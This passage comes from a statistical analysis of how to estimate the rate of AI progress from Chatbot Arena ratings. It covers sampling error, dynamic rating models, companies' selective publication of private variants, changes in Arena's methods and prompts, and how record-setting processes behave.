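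The March 2025 copy has 28 proprietary models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI with release dates between 9 April 2024 and 24 February 2025. The 90% line for these models rises by 35 points a quarter. It runs through GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, and only o1-preview and Grok 3 are above it. One inflated score has little influence on the line, which would be the same if Grok 3 had scored 1,450.

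The weakness of the 90% line is that it depends on which models companies choose to release. The median line for the same 28 models rises by only 23 points a quarter, partly because the later releases include cheap models such as o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. Many new small models could similarly flatten the 90% line even while the best models kept improving. An analyst who uses all the models on Arena should therefore check that the mix of large and small models has stayed roughly the same.

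### The average of the top ten

The top ten in Tom's Guide's March 2024 list averaged 1,198 points, and the top ten in the March 2025 copy averaged 1,375, a gain of 177 points in a year, or 44 a quarter. Over the same year, the top score rose by 38 points a quarter and the tenth-place score by 48. The average rose faster than the top score because the lower-ranked models were catching up.

Nearly identical models held several places in both lists, with four versions of GPT-4 in March 2024 and two versions of Grok 3 in March 2025. Averaging only the best model from each of the five leading companies gives almost the same result. That average rose from 1,202 to 1,377, again 44 points a quarter.

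The average rating of all the models in each month's battles is a less useful measure. Chen and colleagues found that it rose from 823 in May 2023 to 1,067 in August 2024, or about 49 points a quarter. All the ratings come from one fit, so they share a scale, but the average also rises whenever the site retires a weak model, even if nobody has released a better one.

### Today's leader against the leader three months ago

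The most direct method is to count how often today's best model beats the best model of three months earlier. If w is the win rate, with ties as half a win, the gain is

400 × log₁₀(w / (1 − w))

A win rate of 55.7% corresponds to a 40-point lead, and one of 51.3% to a 9-point lead. In the March 2025 copy, Grok 3 is 69 points above o1-preview, the best of the listed models three months earlier, so it should have won about 60% of their battles. A much lower actual rate would have meant that part of Grok 3's rating came from beating models other than o1-preview.

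This method needs no anchor and no chain of intermediate models, and both answers come from the same voters on the same day. But the old leader must still be online. Arena retired the March 2023 version of GPT-4 soon after OpenAI moved its service to a new version, and later had to bring it back to collect new votes. The method also needs many battles between the same two models. LMArena released about 140,000 conversations with votes from April to July 2025, so anyone can count direct wins. But with just 30 models in the pool, there would be 435 pairs and about 320 votes per pair on average, which gives a margin of about ±38 points. Arena could make this estimate much more precise by reserving a small share of its traffic for battles between current and former leaders.

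For the test period, the methods that work from ratings give these results:

| Method | Points a quarter |
|---|---|
| Published top scores | 41 |
| One snapshot, from 26 March 2024 | 42 |
| One snapshot, full year to 24 February 2025 | 38 |
| One snapshot, from the record of November 2023 | 30 |
| Regression through eight records | 37 |
| 90% quantile line, four companies | 35 |
| Average of the top ten | 44 |

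Any figure from 35 to 44 fairly describes the year, while the figure of 30 covers a longer period that includes a five-month wait. When comparing this period with a later one, it is more important to use the same method and the same rule for start and end dates in both than to choose a particular method. The one-snapshot method with fixed calendar dates is the best default because it removes movements of the scale and prevents the analyst from choosing a flattering start date.

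### How many votes a gain needs

The differences between these methods are larger than the sampling error, the uncertainty that comes from having a limited number of votes. For two models of equal strength, each decisive vote is like a coin toss, so the observed win rate after n votes has a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / n) = 0.5/√n

To turn this into points, divide it by how much the win rate changes per point of rating. The slope of the rating formula at win rate p is p(1 − p) × ln(10)/400, which is 0.00144 at p = 0.5. One point of rating is worth 0.144 percentage points of win rate, and therefore

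standard error of a rating = (0.5/√n) / 0.00144 ≈ 350/√n

With 10,000 votes, the standard error of a rating is 3.5 points, so the 95% margin is about ±7 points (1.96 × 3.5). If two ratings have independent errors of this size, the variances add, so the standard error of the difference is √2 × 3.5, or 4.9 points, and the margin is about ±10.

Battles between unevenly matched models provide less information, so the 350 in 350/√N rises to about 410 against an opponent 200 points weaker and about 600 against one 400 points weaker. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the rule as 400/√N, which would be exact if every opponent were about 190 points stronger or weaker.

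Ties work in the opposite direction. A tie counts as half a win, close to the expected result between equal models, so it adds almost no noise. In the votes that Chen and colleagues studied, 36% were ties or "both are bad", which would reduce the margin by about a fifth. The intervals in the March 2025 copy fit this corrected rule well up to some 25,000 votes:

| Model | Votes | Interval in the copy | Simple rule | Corrected for ties |
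|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command A | 3,000 | +9/−10 | ±12.4 | ±9.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 6,248 | +8/−6 | ±8.6 | ±6.9 |
| Grok 3 preview | 9,871 | +5/−6 | ±6.9 | ±5.5 |
| o1 | 24,350 | +4/−3 | ±4.4 | ±3.5 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 117,780 | +3/−3 | ±2.0 | ±1.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 202,722 | +3/−2 | ±1.5 | ±1.2 |

Above that, the actual intervals shrink more slowly than the rule predicts, probably because the rule treats the opponents' ratings as known. Those ratings and the anchor's have their own errors, which more votes for Claude 3 Opus can't remove.

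When two models have n votes each, the margin of error is smaller than a gain of g points if n exceeds 2 × (680/g)². The table shows the number of votes needed under this rule, and for an 80% chance of detecting the gain, for a gain of 40 points and for one of 9, which is close to the quarterly rate in 2026. The 80% chance requires more votes because, when the margin of error equals the true gain, half of all estimates will fall below that gain and fail to exclude zero.

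| | Gain of 40 points | Gain of 9 points |
|---|---|---|
| Votes per model, margin equal to the gain | 580 | 11,400 |
| Votes per model, 80% chance of detection | 1,200 | 23,400 |
| Direct battles, margin equal to the gain | 290 | 5,700 |
| Direct battles, 80% chance of detection | 590 | 11,700 |

Arena lists no model with fewer than 1,000 votes, so it can nearly always distinguish a 40-point gain from zero. A 9-point gain is harder to detect, because when a new leader and its predecessor each have 3,000 votes, the margin of error on the gain is about ±18 points, twice the gain itself. This is a reason to wait a few weeks for more votes before judging a single quarter, or to measure over a longer window. Four quarterly gains of 9 points add up to 36, and about 720 votes per model would distinguish that from zero.

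For the year to February 2025, the intervals in the copy imply a margin of about ±6 points on the total gain, or less than ±2 points a quarter. Sampling error is therefore too small to explain why one method gives 35 and another 44; the estimates differ because the methods measure different things.

All these calculations treat votes as independent, but there is evidence that they aren't entirely. When Chen and colleagues estimated the trend in "both are bad" votes, allowing for events that affected all votes in the same week raised the standard error from 0.07 to 0.18. The effect on win rates may be smaller. If such events also affect ratings, collecting more votes in the same week would add little precision, so it would be better to spread them over more weeks.

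### Why errors within a snapshot are correlated

The margin of ±10 for a difference assumed that the errors of the two ratings have nothing to do with each other. Within one snapshot they do, since a single fit produces all the ratings at once. The variance of a difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the two errors tend to go in the same direction.

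Suppose the new leader and the old one each have 10,000 votes against a third model, C, which gives each a standard error of 3.5 points relative to C. C's rating relative to the anchor depends on 2,500 votes and has a standard error of 7 points. Each leader's standard error relative to the anchor is then √(3.5² + 7²), or about 7.8 points. Any error in C's rating shifts both leaders' ratings by the same amount, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other, and the margin for the gap between them is ±10 points. Treating the two ratings as independent would give ±22.

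Direct battles between the new leader and the old one also link the errors in their ratings. A lucky run of wins by the new leader raises its rating and lowers the old leader's, so the errors go in opposite directions. Ten thousand direct battles alone would give a margin of ±7 for the gap, because the same votes determine both ratings.

The published intervals don't include covariances, so readers can't use them to calculate the exact margin of error for a gap. Someone with the votes can calculate it by bootstrapping, which Arena adopted for its own intervals when it moved to the Bradley–Terry model. The analyst draws a new set of votes at random from the old set, with repeats allowed, refits all the ratings and records the gap between the two leaders. After a few hundred rounds, the range spanned by the middle 95% of the recorded gaps is the interval. The same procedure works for a regression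 slope or a top-ten average, and the analyst can pick the leader again in each round.

Requiring that two intervals not overlap is too strict a test for a gain. For its rank spread, Arena counts one model as definitely ahead of another only if their intervals don't overlap, which takes a lead of 14 points when both margins are ±7. If the errors in the two scores are independent, a lead of 10 points is already statistically significant. Two leaders can therefore share a rank spread even when there is good evidence of a gain.

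Errors are also correlated between snapshots. Claude 3 Opus's rating in March 2025 is based partly on the same votes as its rating in March 2024, so its 6-point change is less likely to be due to chance alone than if the two ratings were independent.

### Models that let strength change over time

Chess ratings have to track players whose strength changes. The US Chess Federation bases Elo's K, which sets the size of each rating adjustment, on how many games a player has completed, so a newcomer's rating changes faster than a veteran's.

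Mark Glickman's *Parameter Estimation in Large Dynamic Paired Comparison Experiments* (1999) replaces this rule of thumb with a probability model. Each player's strength takes a random step between rating periods, and the system tracks both a rating and its uncertainty. In Glicko, the rating system that came out of this work, the uncertainty grows while a player is inactive:

new uncertainty² = old uncertainty² + c² × time since the last game

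Here c sets how fast strength can drift. A player who returns after two years has an uncertain rating, so the next few results move it a lot.

Glicko only works forwards, so a win today never changes the estimate of how strong a player was last year. Rémi Coulom's *Whole-History Rating* (2008), developed for the game of Go, removes that limitation. It estimates a whole curve for every player from all the games at once, on the assumption that

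strength at time t₂ − strength at time t₁ has mean 0 and variance w² × |t₂ − t₁|

With a small w the curves are almost flat, and with a large w they follow recent results closely. If a player's opponents later turn out to have been stronger than they seemed, the player's past rating rises too. *TrueSkill Through Time* (Dangauthier, Herbrich and colleagues, 2007) uses similar random steps and passes information forwards and backwards through the record until the estimates stop changing. The paper applies this method to about 150 years of chess to compare players who had never met.

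For a language model with fixed weights, the drift parameter (c or w) should be zero, and at zero Whole-History Rating becomes essentially a Bradley–Terry fit. Letting the rating drift anyway would make it less precise for the same number of votes. A model with 1,000 votes a month for a year has a margin of error of about ±6 points if all the votes are used to estimate one rating, and about ±22 if each month is rated separately. Whole-History Rating with drift would give a margin somewhere in between.

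Some evidence suggests that the ratings of fixed versions are stable. After Arena brought back the March 2023 version of GPT-4, about 1,000 new votes showed it performing as well as before. Chen and colleagues have much more data. In 2024 the stronger of two unchanged models won 66.5% of decisive votes, which is a lead of 119 rating points. The 95% interval for the change in that share over 7.4 months ran from −1.9 to +1.9 percentage points, which limits the change in the average lead to about 15 rating points, or 6 per quarter. A change of 6 points is small compared with a quarterly gain of 40 points but not with a gain of 9. The share was less stable in 2023, when it fell to 9.4 percentage points below its May level, though on relatively few votes.

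The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) recommends Glicko for language models on different grounds. A team there compared four rating systems and found that Glicko gave the most consistent results when some models had far more comparisons than others, while Bradley–Terry could make a new model look too strong. This is a concern at the top of the leaderboard, where o1-preview lost 20 points after its debut. But we can address it by allowing for the uncertainty of new ratings, without assuming that a fixed model changes.

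Time-varying ratings make more sense for names that don't refer to a fixed model. Of the 129 models in the log that Chen and colleagues used, 23 were aliases that could change, such as a company's default chatbot. One could also treat a company's successive flagship models as a single "player" whose strength changes over time. That would give a rate of progress and its uncertainty, but both would partly reflect the assumption that strength changes in small, steady steps. A company that releases a much better model once a year would appear to improve between releases, even though its flagship model hadn't changed.

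## Selective publication and changes in method, prompts and voters

More votes reduce sampling error, but they don't correct the distortion when a company tests ten models and publishes the best score, or when Arena changes how it counts. Some of these distortions are larger than the 2026 gain of about 9 points a quarter. A distortion that adds the same number of points to every leader raises the whole frontier series but leaves the gains unchanged, so it produces a false change of rate only if it grows or shrinks over time.

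### The best of several equal variants

Suppose a company tests k variants of a model that voters would like equally well and publishes the one with the highest score. Each score is the same true rating plus a random error, so the published variant is just the one with the largest error. The chance that all k errors lie below a value x is Φ(x)^k, where Φ(x) is the chance that a single normally distributed error does. It follows that the largest error averages 1/√π, or 0.56 standard errors, for two variants.

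| Variants tested | Expected excess, in standard errors | In points, with 1,000 votes each | With 3,000 votes each | With 10,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 13 | 7 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 | 5 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 | 7 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 | 8 |

The excess grows more slowly with each additional variant. Testing ten variants instead of one adds 1.5 standard errors, and testing fifty instead of ten adds only another 0.7. After release, the excess shrinks if the rating pools the private votes with later ones. For a model with 3,000 private votes, half the excess remains after 3,000 later votes and a tenth remains after 27,000.

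Even if nobody tests in private, the frontier is the highest of several noisy scores, so it tends to be too high. If the number of equally good contenders for first place grows from three to twelve, each with 10,000 votes, the top score will on average be 6 points too high instead of 3. Adding close contenders therefore makes progress look slightly faster than it is.

### Private testing before release

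Arena published its rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024 (LMSYS, 2024). The site adds each model under an anonymous label and keeps it until its rating stabilises or the company withdraws it. The company then receives the result privately, along with a sample of up to 20% of the votes. A company could therefore test several variants and release only the best.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, tried to find out how often this happened. They combined records of about 2 million battles and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. To find the private models, they collected 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the unnamed models which company had made them. They counted 27 private variants from Meta, all in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google. Another 16 Meta variants were on the leaderboard for image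 understanding. They found no private variants from academic labs.

Models sometimes misidentify their maker, so these counts are approximate. Several members of the team also worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. They began the study after noticing that one of those models appeared in fewer battles than its rivals.

The team then tested the effect of multiple entries on the live site, using Cohere's image-understanding models. Two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each rating had a margin of about ±21 points, so the difference has a standard error of about 15 points, and a 17-point gap could easily arise by chance. With such margins, publishing only the higher-rated of two identical copies adds about 6 points on average. Two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 1,059 and 1,097. That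 gap is slightly larger than chance would usually produce, but Singh and colleagues chose this example to show the extremes.

A simulation in the same paper suggested much larger gains, but the text puts them at about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that the result depends on how widely the simulated variants differ, which Singh and colleagues had chosen arbitrarily. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on LMArena's side of the dispute, describes a simulation of identical variants based on real Arena votes. LMArena puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The table gives 14 points for this case, but ties make ratings about a fifth more precise. Correcting for them reduces the gain to 11 or 12 points, so LMArena's figure is about what theory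 predicts for identical variants.

But companies rarely test identical variants. If the variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of τ points and each score has a standard error of σ, then

expected excess of the best score = E × √(τ² + σ²)

where E is the number of standard errors in the table's second column. A share τ²/(τ² + σ²) of the excess is a real difference between models, and the rest is luck. Suppose a company tests ten variants with 3,000 votes each, and their true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points. The best score is then about 32 points above the average variant. About 29 of those points are real and only 3 are luck, so later votes will remove very little of the excess.

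LMArena regards the real part as harmless because a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. That is reasonable if the model Arena's voters prefer is also the best for other purposes. Otherwise, a company that uses Arena scores to choose which model to release gains rating points without a matching gain in capability.

Training on Arena's data can have the same effect. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of a small Cohere model, with 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples taken from Arena battles. They compared each version with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, using OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge.

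| Share of Arena data | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Equivalent in rating points | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | −205 | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | −51 | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | −1 | 65.9% |

The model improved on Arena-style prompts but not on general knowledge. LMArena points out that no human voted in this experiment, so the 204-point gain is weak evidence of how large the effect would be on the leaderboard. Some improvement there is plausible, because prompts on Arena repeat. In a sample of 197,217 conversations that Cohere received through Arena, removing duplicates and near-duplicates cut the number by a fifth on average. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

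### A boost that starts and then stops growing

In this invented case, the best model's true rating rises by 30 points every quarter. In the second quarter, companies begin choosing among many variants, which adds 30 points to the leader's measured rating. They stop doing this in the fifth quarter.

| Quarter | True gain | Boost from selection at the end of the quarter | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
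| 1 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 2 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 4 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 5 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

Progress seems to halve in the third quarter, although nothing about the models or the selection has changed since the second. A practice that continues unchanged raises scores only once, when it starts. To get the same rise again, a company has to test many more variants each time. If the variants' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, testing ten variants instead of one adds 31 points to the best score, but testing 27 instead of ten adds only 9. In the training experiment, too, most of the improvement came from the first 30% of Arena data.

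If private testing and training on Arena's data spread during 2024 and early 2025, some of that period's gains were a one-time boost, and a slower rate afterwards would be partly a return to normal. There is no count of private variants before or after early 2025 to settle this. Singh and colleagues suspect that private testing began before early 2025. They note that Google took first place on 14 November 2024, lost it to OpenAI on 20 November and regained it the next day with another version, which is hard without several candidates in testing.

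The top score gained about 154 points in the year to February 2025. If a growing boost supplied 30 of them, the true rate was about 31 points a quarter instead of 38. That would exaggerate a later slowdown, but it wouldn't be enough to make a steady 9 points a quarter look like 38. To make a steady 38 points a quarter look like 9 during 2026, a boost would have to shrink by 29 points every quarter.

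In a single snapshot, older leaders have usually had time to collect many fresh votes, which reduce the effect of early luck on their scores. The newest leader's score still includes most of its luck, so the most recent gain is the most likely to be too high, and a slowdown at the end of the series will tend to look smaller than it is.

### Llama 4 Maverick and the rules since

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick after an experimental version that the public couldn't download, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, had ranked at or near the top of Arena. In a statement reproduced by the software developer and blogger Simon Willison (2025), Arena's operators said that the experimental version was customised for human preference and that Meta should have made this clearer. They published more than 2,000 of its battles, tightened their rules and promised to add the downloadable version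 to the leaderboard.

If a customised model takes first place, the frontier series will contain a rating that no available model has. A frontier series should therefore include only models that people could use.

Arena's team replied to Singh and colleagues' *The Leaderboard Illusion* that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, objected that a company can still test dozens of models and release only the one with the best score. He asked for a note beside each leading model giving the number of variants tested and their scores. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit each company to a few variants at a time, for example three.

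Arena adopted a milder measure. In its reply to the paper, it had proposed marking a rating as provisional until the model received 2,000 fresh votes after release, but only if the company had tested more than ten models in parallel. According to LMArena's changelog, since 18 September 2025 the leaderboard has shown a "preliminary" tag on the score of any model tested anonymously before its release, until the model has enough fresh votes. Under the later rules in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena keeps the tag and also removes a model if developers can't access it for at least 30 days after launch.

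The preliminary tag helps reduce the effect of luck, and an analyst can leave the tagged scores out of the series. But the tag doesn't affect selection among variants that really differ. Arena's FAQ still describes companies testing varying numbers of variants, with only the released model's score added to the leaderboard.

### Changes in the way Arena counts

Arena has also changed its own method several times. These are the main changes that could have moved text ratings.

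| Date | Change | Known effect |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | A Bradley–Terry fit replaced Elo updates | The order of votes stopped mattering |
| August 2024 | Style control introduced as an option, later the default | Different for each model; in March 2025 it changed which model was first |
| 27 May 2025 | New interface, with further battles after a vote | Lowered all Gemini models; raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick |
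| 14 July 2025 | Stricter removal of repeated prompts and of attempts to identify models | Removed about 10% and under 4% of votes; effect on ratings unknown |
| 23 July 2025 | Battles weighted inversely to their frequency; intervals from a formula instead of resampling | Wider intervals and more shared ranks |
| 8 September 2025 | Filter for image requests sent to text models | Unknown |
| 17 September 2025 | Filter for users with statistically abnormal voting patterns | Unknown |
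| 13 January 2026 | New data pipeline that applies filters more consistently | Minimal changes in rank; larger swings for models with few votes |
| 12 May 2026 | Votes from ordinary chats included, with earlier ones from March added gradually | Slight shifts in scores; narrower intervals; harder and longer prompts |

It is uncertain when style control became the default. On 26 August 2025, LMArena announced that its search leaderboard would go back to the ordinary fit by default because style affected votes differently there, which implies that style control was already the default elsewhere. LMArena's changelog begins on 14 July 2025 and has no entry for the switch, so the switch probably came before then.

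Style control changes each model's rating by a different amount, so no single figure describes the size of the shift. An analyst can measure the shift in the top rating for any date by comparing the two text subsets of Arena's public dataset, one with style control and one without.

Some of these changes affect only the calculation. When Arena adopts a new filter or weighting, it can apply it to old votes too, so all the ratings in a later snapshot come from the same method. A series of published top scores can mix methods, because each score was calculated with the method used at the time. If a new filter lowers the leader's score by 8 points, the published gain falls by 8 points in that quarter only, so one such change could explain a single slow quarter but not three in a row.

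Analysts can measure the size of such a jump using retired models, meaning those that have left the site. These models collect no new votes, so their ratings relative to the anchor should barely change from week to week. If many of their ratings jump on the day of a method change, the change in method is probably the cause, and analysts can use those jumps to estimate how much it moved the leaders' ratings.

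Other changes affect the votes themselves, and recalculating the ratings cannot undo them. For example, under the interface introduced in May 2025, models in the later battles of a session often have to build on another company's answer. LMArena's July 2025 analysis of score changes compares votes from before and after the switch. Ratings based on the first votes in each session differed somewhat from ratings based on all votes. Including later votes lowered the ratings of every Gemini model and of OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-4.1, but raised the rating of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The default ChatGPT model's results hardly changed.

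The Gemini models declined less when the earlier answer also came from a Gemini model. In 2026 Arena found a similar bias in battles inside ordinary chats, where a model had an advantage if a model from the same company had written the earlier answers. Arena added a correction for this to the fit. The 2025 finding affects trend estimates because models retired before 27 May 2025 were never rated under these conditions. If 30% of a new leader's votes come from later in a session and it performs 20 points worse in those votes, its overall rating is about 6 points lower than it would have been under the old interface.

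### Changes in the prompts

A rating is roughly an average of a model's strengths on different kinds of prompt, weighted by how often users submit each kind. Suppose a new model leads the old one by 60 points on coding and by 20 on everything else. Its overall lead is about 26 points if coding makes up 15% of prompts, and about 30 if coding makes up 26%. The change in prompts adds about 4 points to the lead, although neither model has changed.

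Users' prompts have changed by similar amounts. Singh and colleagues found that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Russian alone rose from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. LMArena reported in July 2025 that coding and hard prompts had increased substantially, reaching 26% and 37% of the total, respectively, under the new interface.

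Part of an apparent shift in the mix of prompts can come from how they are labelled. LMArena uses a language model to sort prompts into categories, and it replaced that model during the period it studied. Only 57% of the prompts the old model labelled "instruction following" belonged in that category, compared with 89% for the new one. The new model also missed more of the prompts that did belong. The category shrank suddenly, mostly because of the new labels. Such a change can affect the trend within a category, but not a rating based on all prompts.

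It is uncertain whether changes in the mix of prompts make progress look faster or slower. Harder prompts tend to separate strong models from weak ones more clearly, as LMArena found for its Expert category, the most demanding 5.5% of prompts. A shift towards harder prompts would then widen the gaps between models and make recent progress look faster. Fitting the ratings separately for each language and type of prompt, then averaging them with constant weights, holds the mix fixed but widens the margins of error.

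### Retired models and comparisons across years

Arena can't keep every model in its battles, because companies switch off old versions and weak models use up votes that could go to new ones. Singh and colleagues found that by April 2025, 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, including about 88% of models with downloadable weights and 80% of proprietary ones. The official list of retired models had only 47 names.

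Retirement wouldn't matter if gaps between models stayed the same under all conditions. But each retired model's rating reflects the prompts and voters of its own time, and this can change the apparent rate of progress. Suppose models called Old, Middle and New each set a record:

| | Middle's lead over Old | New's lead over Middle | Apparent trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three rated on today's prompts | 90 | 60 | Slowing |
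| Old retired, and rated only on earlier, easier prompts | 60 | 60 | Steady |

In this example, retirement hides a slowdown, but it would have created a false one if the earlier prompts had separated Old and Middle more clearly than today's prompts do.

Singh and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a simulation with four models and two kinds of task. One model beat another 90% of the time on the first task but 20% on the second. The first thousand battles mostly used the first task, and the next thousand mostly used the second. Removing one model halfway through changed the final ranking, even though the remaining models performed as before. The simulation had large differences between tasks, so it shows that the error can occur but not how large it is on Arena.

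In the extreme case, retirement could leave two groups of models that never met, and the votes would then say nothing about the gap between them. A second simulation with seven models produced wrong ranks when few pairs played each other. Arena is at less risk of this than the number of retirements suggests. LMArena explained in August 2025 that its fit uses battles against models no longer on the list, so retired models still connect old and new ones. (On the same day it began including those battles in its published vote counts, so a jump in the counts at that date doesn't mean that ratings suddenly became more precise.)

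Reserving some battles for former leaders would also help. Open-weight models are well suited to this because anyone can keep running them after their developer stops offering them. A few hundred new votes a month for each model would show whether the gaps between old leaders widen or shrink as conditions change, and the analyst could use those changes to correct the early part of the series.

### Voters who become harder to please

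Chen and colleagues have the best evidence on whether voters changed. They used 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models whose versions were fixed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month (standard error 0.18), and by 1.91 points a month in 2024 alone. The share of votes that picked a winner fell correspondingly, and the share of ordinary ties didn't change.

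Harder questions don't seem to be the main reason for the rise. After Chen and colleagues adjusted for language, subject and difficulty, it was still 1.63 points a month. On easy English prompts it was 1.30 points. Changes to the site and differences in how companies ran their models didn't account for the rise either.

A change in who votes can't be the whole explanation, because individual voters also became harsher. When the same voter judged the same two models more than a month apart, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 2.30 points a month. New voters also started out harsher the later they arrived, by 1.25 points a month. People probably raised their standards as they got used to better AI, although the vote log has only network addresses to identify voters and doesn't include the text of prompts or answers.

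The stronger model's share of decisive votes was steadier. It fell by up to 9.4 percentage points in 2023, settled at 4 to 6 points below its May 2023 level from December, and was flat in 2024. For a given pair of models, a drop from 70% to 65% would shrink the stronger model's lead from 147 rating points to 108. Gains measured in the leaderboard's first months may therefore be too large compared with later ones, which would create a false slowdown between 2023 and 2024. The evidence is thin, since only 8% of the votes date from 2023 and they cover a small set of early models.

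Because "both are bad" votes count as half a win for each side, a rise in their share compresses the ratings even when the relative judgement is stable. This is an inference from the fit, and Chen and colleagues don't measure it. With a share b of such votes and no ordinary ties, a model that wins a share p of the decisive ones has a score of

w = (1 − b) × p + b/2

For a true lead of 100 points, p is 0.64. If b rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, as it did in the fourteen pairs with many votes in both years, the measured lead would shrink from 84 points to 76.

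Even this calculation probably overstates the effect at the frontier, because it follows two unchanging models as voters become harsher, while successive leaders improve. "Both are bad" votes made up 19.4% of all battles in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, almost no change, because better models offset harsher voters. With those shares, the measured lead goes from 80 points to 79. The compression mainly affects gaps between old models that are still collecting votes.

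Only a far larger change could explain a drop from 40 points a quarter to 9. For small gaps, the measured gap is roughly the true gap multiplied by the share of decisive votes, which was about 64% in 2024. If the true gains had stayed the same, only about 14% of votes could be decisive now. The published data for unchanged pairs end in August 2024, but a change of that size would be obvious in any later sample of votes.

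Since spring 2026, votes from battles inside ordinary chats have had the opposite effect, widening the measured gaps because all of these votes are decisive. Arena turns 10% of ordinary chat sessions into such battles and discards those in which the user skips the vote. If these votes made up a quarter of the total and 64% of the others were decisive, the overall decisive share would rise to 73%, and a gain of 9 points would appear as about 10. They would have to make up about a third of all votes to cancel the whole compression from 84 points to 76. Arena says that they add meaningfully to the daily volume but doesn't give their share. At any share, they make gains in 2026 look larger, so they can't explain why the top score has risen so slowly.

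## Telling a steady trend from a series of jumps

The timing and luck of individual releases can turn a quarterly gain of 40 points into one of 9, but changes in counting are too small to do that. The frontier rises only when a company releases a new best model, so even perfectly steady progress produces flat stretches and jumps.

### Why the frontier is a staircase

Statisticians call a series like the frontier a running maximum. Suppose the best model that companies could release improves at a steady 40 points per quarter. They release the best model they have on day 0, when its rating is 1,400, and again on days 30, 150, 165 and 270.

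| Quarter | Underlying gain | Releases | Gain in the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | Day 30 | 13 |
| 2 | 40 | Days 150 and 165 | 59 |
| 3 | 40 | Day 270 | 46 |

Uneven release dates make steady progress seem to quadruple in speed and then slow down. At any moment, the gap between the best released model and the best model that could be built equals the progress made since the last release.

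A change in how often companies release models has a similar effect. In this example, the frontier is 7 points behind on average with monthly releases and 20 points behind with quarterly releases. A switch from monthly to quarterly releases therefore widens the gap once, by about 13 points, and the frontier then rises at the old rate.

### A line, a broken line and random jumps

There are three simple descriptions of what lies behind such a staircase. In a straight line plus noise, ratings rise with release date at a constant slope b, as in the regression through the records, and each model's rating also has an independent random error. In a line with a trend break, the slope is b until some date τ and b + d afterwards, so a slowdown means that d is negative. With random jumps there is no line at all:

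frontier today = frontier at the start + the sum of all jumps since

The jumps arrive at random, at a constant average rate, and their sizes are random too.

Mathematicians have worked out how often a straight line plus noise produces records. They call it the linear drift model, and it first served to study records in athletics. If there is no improvement, the nth attempt has a chance of 1/n of beating all the earlier ones, whatever the distribution of luck, so the fiftieth has a 2% chance. With steady improvement, the chance settles at a constant level instead, which *Records in stochastic processes* (2012) derives for several distributions. For normally distributed errors it is

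chance of a record = ∫ φ(x) × Φ(x + c) × Φ(x + 2c) × Φ(x + 3c) × … dx

where φ is the normal density and c is the improvement per release, in standard deviations of the error. Each Φ is the chance that one earlier model falls short of the new one. The table applies this formula to one release a month, with errors that have a standard deviation of 20 points.

| Progress per release | Releases that set a record | Average wait for a record | Average jump |
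|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 51% | 2.0 months | 20 points |
| 5 points | 33% | 3.1 months | 15 points |

When the rate of progress halves, the waits between jumps become only about 50% longer and the jumps about a quarter smaller, so neither change alone shows the full slowdown.

Random jumps can produce long slow periods even when the underlying process doesn't change. Suppose there are two jumps a quarter on average, with an average size of 20 points, and small jumps are more common than large ones (an exponential distribution). The average gain is 40 points a quarter, but its standard deviation is also 40. A given three-quarter period has a 5% chance of a total gain of 27 points or less, or at most 9 a quarter. If the jumps are half as frequent and twice as large, the chance rises to 16%.

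| | Straight line plus noise | Line with a trend break | Random jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits between records | Same average throughout, but long after an exceptionally good model | Longer on average after a slowdown | Same average throughout, whatever happened before |
| Size of jumps | Same average throughout | Smaller on average after a slowdown | Same average throughout, unrelated to the waits |
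| Next quarter | Back to the line, so a slow period leads to a catch-up | Continues at the new slope | Average gain from today's level, with no catch-up |

The three models can give very different forecasts for the next quarter. Suppose the frontier rose by 40 points a quarter for years and then by 9 a quarter for three quarters, which leaves it 93 points below the old line. The straight line predicts a gain of 133 points in the next quarter, the broken line predicts 9, and random jumps predict 40. If the noise is only about 10 points, a shortfall of 93 would be good evidence against the straight line, but it would not rule out random jumps.

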